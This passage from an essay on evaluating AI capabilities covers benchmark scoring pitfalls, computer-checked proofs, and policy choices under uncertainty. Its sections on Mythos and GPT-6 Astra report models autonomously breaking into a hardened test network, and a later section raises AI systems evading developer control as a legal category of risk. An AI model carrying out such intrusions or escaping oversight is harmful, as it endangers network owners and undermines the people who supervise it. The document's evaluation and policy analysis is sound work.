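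*ShellBench* (2026) compares seven sets of professional tasks, which also differ in how they are marked. In GDPval, experts choose between a model's work and a professional's without knowing which is which, while AutomationBench uses a program to check whether 47 simulated apps end up in the right state. Only AutomationBench includes a safety component, so an agent could get full marks on the other six for finishing a job even if it did some damage along the way.

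DAYJOB's marking is especially strict. Its tasks would take a professional about 14 hours in healthcare and 17 in finance, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. The median healthcare task has 47.5 criteria. If a system met each one 97% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would pass

0.97^47.5 ≈ 24%

of the tasks. A pass rate of 24.7% is therefore compatible with work that is nearly right almost everywhere. In practice failures tend to come together, because one wrong input can spoil many results, so the agents probably met fewer than 97% of the criteria. The marking can also be at fault. An AI judge applies the rubric, and if it wrongly rejected 1% of correct items at random, even perfect work would pass only about 62% of the time.

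The failures can still do harm. Finley and colleagues describe agents that accepted a premise in the request although the records contradicted it, and agents that carried a wrong figure through an otherwise consistent analysis. A manager who skimmed such a report might miss the error. In finance or medicine, a report that is 97% right can be worse than no report if nobody knows which 3% is wrong.

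### Two scores from one exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people can see a trend that isn't there. More than 250 professionals helped build the exam by contributing projects they had already completed, which had taken hours to weeks. A program usually marks the result, and often the work must first pass a basic check. For example, a cutting path for a machine tool scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest of the path is.

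In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 26.2% of "all the assignments". The researchers collected 1,490 assignments, but the published results came from a public set of 152. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 59.3% on the same benchmark, without specifying how it was calculated. The two figures suggest that the success rate more than doubled in about six weeks.

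PYMNTS counted only tasks with full marks, while OpenAI used the average score, which includes partial credit. *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from Berkeley RDI, the group that runs the benchmark, had already given both scores for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's table shows the average, 53.6. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard, lists both scores for each system.

| System | Full marks | Average score |
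|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 26.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% | 63.2% |

On the same measure, Astra completed about 52 of the 152 tasks and GPT-5.5 about 40, which is steady progress but far less than a doubling. The change was sharper on the 38 tasks in the hardest tier. No system in Sun and colleagues' results completed more than one of them, but Opus 5.5 later completed six.

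Comparing scores across versions of the exam can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra gets full marks on 42.6% of the 122 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does so on 47.5%. That is an improvement of about 5 points, but using GPT-6 Astra's score from the old version would make it look like 13.

The exam covers only part of each profession, because every task needs an outcome that a program or a precise rubric can check. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" for this reason. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare its maps and characters with the original. This makes the marking fair but leaves out the hardest part of a game designer's job, deciding what the game should be.

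Researchers also disagree about which occupations to test. Sun and colleagues drew on the US government's list of occupations to cover the digital economy broadly. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call that a mistake. They prefer fields where the best models are worth their price, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leave out government and real estate. Their approach suits a company deciding whether to pay for the best model, but a labour ministry would learn more from the broader set.

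### Proofs that a computer can check

The quality of a mathematical proof is much less open to argument than that of a marketing plan or a game. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 came with a version in a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Neither Chollet nor Searle would have grounds to deny that the theorem is proved, though Chollet could still call the search for the proof inefficient and Searle could deny that the system understood it. The system could have learned methods from people's work, but it could not have memorised the answer, because nobody had one.

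People still have to confirm that the theorem in the computer file is the one they wanted. In November, physicists appointed by OpenAI confirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. Linford (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the company had not released the 1,147-page written proof. Until it does, outsiders will find it harder to tell which ideas are new and where they came from.

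An AI's proof of a famous problem is strong evidence against the claim that AI could never do original mathematics. It provides less evidence about how likely the system is to solve the next problem, because a company announces the problems its AI has solved and may not list all the ones it tried. Even a low success rate can be good enough in mathematics, where a checker can reject the failed proofs, but few other jobs have such a checker.

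GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, yet in Epoch's test it mistook blank runs caused by its own low token budget for a discovery about other models. A proof checker would have stopped at a false step, but nothing in Epoch's test stopped Astra from drawing a false conclusion. People who assume that a system able to prove such theorems can also run a sound experiment are generalizing from one skill, as people once did with chess.

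It can also be hard to say whose ability a proof demonstrates. Astra only formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, which another model had found, but it had a larger part in two results about prime numbers that OpenAI published when it launched Astra. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI says Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. The other result concerns unusually large gaps, where OpenAI says Astra improved a term that had stood for more than 80 years.

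"Helped" could mean that Astra had the main idea, or that it worked out the details of someone else's. OpenAI published an abridged record of the model's reasoning with both proofs, which makes the question easier to investigate. The answer matters for forecasting whether a laboratory could repeat the success without the mathematician, though it doesn't affect whether the theorems are true.

### What a workplace can find out

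Sun and colleagues argue that AI's high test scores have brought little economic change largely because the tests leave out real, valuable work. Hong and colleagues suggest a further reason: a system that scores 65% on a task still needs a person to find and fix every mistake. When it reaches 100%, the person can hand the task over, so the effects may arrive suddenly, one task at a time. Both explanations are plausible, but neither takes much account of how people organise the work. A firm can get little from a capable system, as the physicians at first did from GPT-4, and an outsider who judged the system by that firm's results would underrate it.

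The same dependence makes it hard to apply results from one workplace to another. Epoch's researchers concluded that current models cannot replace workers, "at least not at Epoch", and they were right to add that qualification. The models they tested had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a new employee could usually ask a question or revise a draft. A company that lets an agent do the same might get acceptable work, or might find that answering its questions takes longer than doing the job.

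Results from real work also go out of date quickly. Epoch published its results for Fable 5.1 in late October, and by 9 November Mollick was writing about Fable 5.2. A randomised trial takes months, and METR's experience suggests that such trials become harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

The cooperative in the invented case could still run a small trial. For each month, it could draw lots to decide whether the system reconciles the accounts or the treasurer does it by hand, and record the hours spent, including corrections. After a year it would have good evidence about its own books, but the system it tested would probably no longer be on sale.

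## What each error costs in law and policy

The cooperative could spend a year testing its system because a mistake in its accounts would do little lasting harm. Legislators, regulators and AI companies often have to decide sooner and on worse evidence. They need to compare the harm of underrating a system with the harm of overrating it, but they don't need to be sure what it can do.

### When to act on an uncertain capability

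Suppose the cooperative worries that its system could move money out of the bank account without permission, and considers requiring a second signature on every payment. Let p be the probability that the system has this ability. If the cooperative takes the precaution and the system lacks the ability, it has paid F for a false alarm. If it takes no precaution and the system has the ability, it has missed a real danger, which leaves it worse off by M than it would have been with the precaution. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of not acting is p × M, so the cooperative should act when

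p > F / (F + M)

If second signatures cost £200 a year and a miss costs £10,000, the threshold is 200/10,200, or about 2%. The treasurer might put the probability at 60% and the auditor at 5%, but both estimates are above the threshold, so both should vote for second signatures. If the only effective precaution were a supervisor at £10,000 a year, the two costs would be equal and the threshold would be 50%. The treasurer should then vote for the supervisor and the auditor should vote against.

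Under the same formula, someone who wants to rely on a system needs to be much more certain that it has the capability. Suppose the cooperative could let the system file its tax return unchecked. If the system can't do this correctly, the penalties come to £10,000, while hiring an accountant needlessly costs only £200. Acting as if the capability is present here means trusting the system, so the threshold is 10,000/10,200, or about 98%. A cooperative that thought the system was 60% likely to have each ability should guard against theft and still hire the accountant. Someone who only asks whether the system is "intelligent" could easily get one of these decisions wrong.

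People who accept the formula can still disagree about F and M. A dangerous ability does no damage unless somebody uses it or the system acts on its own. If there is only a one in ten chance of that, the expected harm from a miss falls from 50 times the harm from a false alarm to 5 times, and the threshold rises from 2% to 17%. The two errors also hurt different people. A false alarm hurts a company that delays its product, while a miss may hurt patients if criminals shut down their hospital's computers. Some harm is indirect. Bowman expected underclaiming to reduce trust, and repeated false alarms can reduce it too. People also don't agree on how much weight to give a death or a year's delay in medical research.

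### Hacking ability in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access and up to $100 million in usage credits to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before others had similar models. Anthropic later said that a wider release would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had built.

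*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, called for urgent government action. Others suspected a sales pitch. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Marcus added that whether Mythos was AGI was a red herring, since AI can do harm without being AGI. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, accused of alarmism over a video about the model, answered in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

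Even odds were more than enough to justify a restriction if a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm. The restriction delayed useful work by security researchers without access, but Anthropic could loosen it later, and in October it opened its most capable models to security professionals who qualified. A mistaken public release would have been much harder to undo. Doubts about the model were a better argument against burdensome, permanent measures, which take higher odds to justify. The restriction also made those doubts harder to settle, because it kept most outsiders from testing the model.

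Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding flaws in software from exploiting known flaws, two abilities that the public argument had treated as one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had seen little difference between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos, and others because they had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

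The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, and reported four others that weren't real. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, which seems right, but anyone who wanted a single verdict on its hacking ability could have found evidence for either side.

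The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a clear improvement over earlier models. In three of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which no model had done before. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI had no test hard enough to answer that question, but a hurried reader could have mistaken its uncertainty for good news.

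AISI then spent five months building one called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

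Twelve successes out of twelve imply a success rate on this network of at least about 78%, since a less reliable model would have had under a 5% chance of such a run. They are weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security staff were watching for intruders. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small and unusual in not relying on cloud services, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a better harness, a bigger budget or a human helper could make the models more effective than in the test. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their defences, which is sound advice because a review costs little compared with a break-in.

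Specialists had also underestimated how fast this ability would grow. AISI measures it with a time horizon like METR's, and in November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed those projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The ability still has limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the "Elite" tier.

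OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it had firm evidence, because early tests could not rule out a rating of "Critical". Its policy reserves that rating for models that can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI later said that its own results supported the rating, but the precautions would have been reasonable even if the later tests had gone the other way. Someone who acts whenever the probability of danger reaches 2% should expect about 49 false alarms for every real danger in borderline cases, so a single false alarm does not prove bad judgement.

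### The Lighthill report

A country that underrates AI can also lose its researchers. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review work on AI, and published his report the following year. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in using computers to study the brain, but he thought the work meant to connect them, which included building general-purpose robots, had failed to deliver what its supporters promised. One reason was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to search after five steps and 10²⁰ after twenty, so a method that solves a toy problem may be impractical for a real one.

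The council cut its support, and for about a decade only a few British universities did much AI research. In 1983, largely because it feared falling behind Japan, the government launched the Alvey Programme, which put about £350 million of public and private money into computing research, including AI.

Lighthill's criticisms of the programs of 1973 were largely fair, as Dreyfus's had been a few years earlier, but they were a weaker guide to what other methods might achieve. A funder can reasonably keep several groups going even if success seems unlikely, because grants are cheap compared with rebuilding a field after its experts have left. It is hard to say how much Britain lost, because American agencies spent far more over the same period and still waited decades for broadly capable machines.

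### Systems that did not work as claimed

Overattribution has more documented victims. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that even critics of AI tend to assume that it works. For example, a critic may ask whether a hiring program is fair to women without first asking whether it can pick good employees. Raji and colleagues collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. They sorted the causes into impossible tasks, bad engineering, failures that appear only in use, and false or misleading claims.

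In one of their examples, which could have misled the cooperative's treasurer, a start-up called ScaleFactor told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants. Former employees said dozens of human accountants did most of the work, and some customers received books full of errors. In another case, the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition software on members of the US Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence for a match, but the test had used the default setting, which was lower. The software may well have been more reliable at the stricter setting, but at least one police client didn't know it needed to change the default.

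Governments can do more damage than vendors because they can force people to accept the result. In Michigan, a program called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

In 2014, journalists found that some foreign students in Britain had paid others to sit their English tests. The testing company ETS then used voice recognition to look for more cheats. It classified about 33,900 of 58,459 tests (58%) as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check these results. Experts later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. If that is the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, ETS wrongly invalidated between about 340 and 10,200 tests.

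Suppose cancelling an innocent student's visa is ten times as bad as letting a cheat stay. Under the decision rule, officials should then cancel a visa only if they are more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure that the student cheated. An error rate of 1% would meet that standard but one of 30% would not, so officials needed a good estimate of the error rate before they acted. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though few won by disproving the accusation.

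Raji and colleagues explain that under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a misleading claim about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sold AI security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they found weapons. In one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general text had found it only 53% accurate, barely better than chance.

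The FTC cannot protect people from their own mistaken inferences. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. They had inferred that ChatGPT could do legal research because its output read like legal research. One of them had asked it whether a decision was real and believed its answer that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, courts around the world had dealt with hundreds of similar filings. Tools that search a legal database invent fewer cases, but a careful lawyer would still look up every citation, because that takes minutes and a false one can lose a client the case.

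Definitions of AI affect which of these failures officials notice. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that policymakers often define AI by how human-like it is. MIDAS did not resemble a person, so an official with that definition might never have thought to examine it. Exaggerated claims about human-like abilities cause a different problem. Scholars quoted in Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* blame misguided policy and investment decisions on companies that test AI on narrow tasks and then claim it has broad abilities such as "reasoning".

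Raji and colleagues went too far in calling fears about losing control of AI "extremely premature", on the grounds that a system can't be dangerously competent unless it works at all. By the end of 2026, some systems worked well enough to break into a defended network unaided. The evidence about MIDAS and the school scanners still holds, since each product failed at a specific job. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which dozens of governments supported, treated both loss of control and products that don't work as real dangers. It reused Raji and colleagues' list of failures and warned that some would appear only in real use, even if earlier tests were informative.

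### The AGI clause

For several years, a very large sum of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology. Those rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, explains that OpenAI thought AGI too important to become one company's private property. But OpenAI's charter left much room for argument about what AGI was. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it for as long as possible.

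*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the two companies' attempts to repair the clause. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test was easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measured earning power rather than intelligence. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but the agreement did not settle what the experts should look for.

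In April 2026 the companies dropped the idea. Microsoft (2026) announced new terms under which its licence runs through 2032 and OpenAI's payments to it continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied.

The change came before three OpenAI executives gave different answers about whether the company had reached AGI. Under the old terms, lawyers could have fought over those answers for years. When Brockman spoke of the AGI era in September, a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept. At about the same time, Altman said that OpenAI was not quite there, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that it had come 80% of the way.

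Fixed dates suited the payment contract because the companies mainly needed to know when the payments would stop. Lawmakers who want to guard against a dangerous ability can't choose when it will arrive, so they need some other sign of it.

### Compute thresholds and lists of abilities

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Like many definitions of AGI, this doesn't specify how many tasks or how competently. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and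 report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a short list of things that a model might do:

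- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Neither law requires anyone to decide whether a model is intelligent. Lawmakers use computing power, or compute, because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A common estimate of the number of training operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold,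 although the model's abilities would hardly change.

The case for compute is stronger when dangerous abilities appear unintentionally. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes Anthropic as saying that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same pattern across the field. A law that covered only models built for hacking would therefore have missed the models that are best at it.

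A compute threshold can still miss dangerous models. Better training methods allow a smaller model to match an older, larger one. If the compute needed for some ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A good harness can also make a model much more capable without further training. Epoch AI mentions a start-up's claim that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it, but a threshold based on training would not catch this kind of help. The opposite error also happens. A developer can use a huge amount of compute to train a mediocre model and then have to pay for tests the model doesn't need.

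Lists of abilities are closer to what lawmakers care about, but somebody has to test for each ability, and the result depends on how well the tester elicits it. A developer that tests carelessly may find nothing and conclude that it has nothing to manage. A list also leaves out whatever its writers didn't foresee or chose to exclude. The damage MIDAS did to thousands of families would not count as catastrophic under SB 53, even if a frontier model had caused it, because wrongly accusing people of fraud isn't on the list.

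Both laws sensibly combine the two proxies, using compute to determine which developers have to look for danger and the lists to specify what they look for. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to some extra testing, so the threshold can be low. Missing a model at that stage is worse, because nobody may ever test it. The European Act reduces this risk by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold, and it also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold shouldn't be included. California's law requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year, which should help as long as legislators act on them.

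### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in full in January 2025 by a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem behind these laws the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while governments that wait for strong evidence may be too late to prepare. The evidence on hacking changed quickly. Fox observes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 report discussed AI hacking largely as a hypothetical risk, while the 2026 edition described real incidents, including attacks by state-level groups.

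Those who want to prepare before there is proof point out that a test can fail to find a danger that exists. The hacking tests support this argument. In April AISI had no test that could show whether a model was able to attack a well-defended network. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, almost three months before AISI reported that the model could break into such a network. A government that waited for that result would have started preparing after the model was in public use, while relying on OpenAI's safeguards to keep criminals from using that ability.

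In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on speculative abilities. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, which is a serious objection to the decision rule. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, a government should act at a probability of 3% but not at 1%, and no forecaster can reliably tell those two apart for an event without precedent. The rule can also justify almost any precaution, however small p is, if M is set large enough.

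Narayanan and Kapoor prefer what they call resilience, which includes measures that help whether or not the worst fears are right, such as stronger computer security and better accident reporting. They are wary of limiting who can have powerful models, partly because that concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone else less able to defend themselves. The hacking cases support part of their argument, since repairing old software and reassessing defences were worth doing whatever Mythos could do. But Project Glasswing also depended on a restriction, because the partners needed time to make repairs before everyone had the model. A temporary limit can therefore contribute to resilience, though whoever imposes it should have to say when it will end.

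The two sides can therefore agree on measures that are cheap and produce evidence, such as disclosure, incident reports and independent tests. They disagree most about expensive measures such as licensing or a halt to training. One compromise is to write such a measure into law now and bring it into force only when a model passes an agreed test of dangerous abilities. This would work best if abilities grew slowly enough for officials to see that a model was close to passing. But on Zero Energy, a test that took five months to build, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while its successor succeeded in every completed run. Officials would have had no warning before a law tied to that test came into force.
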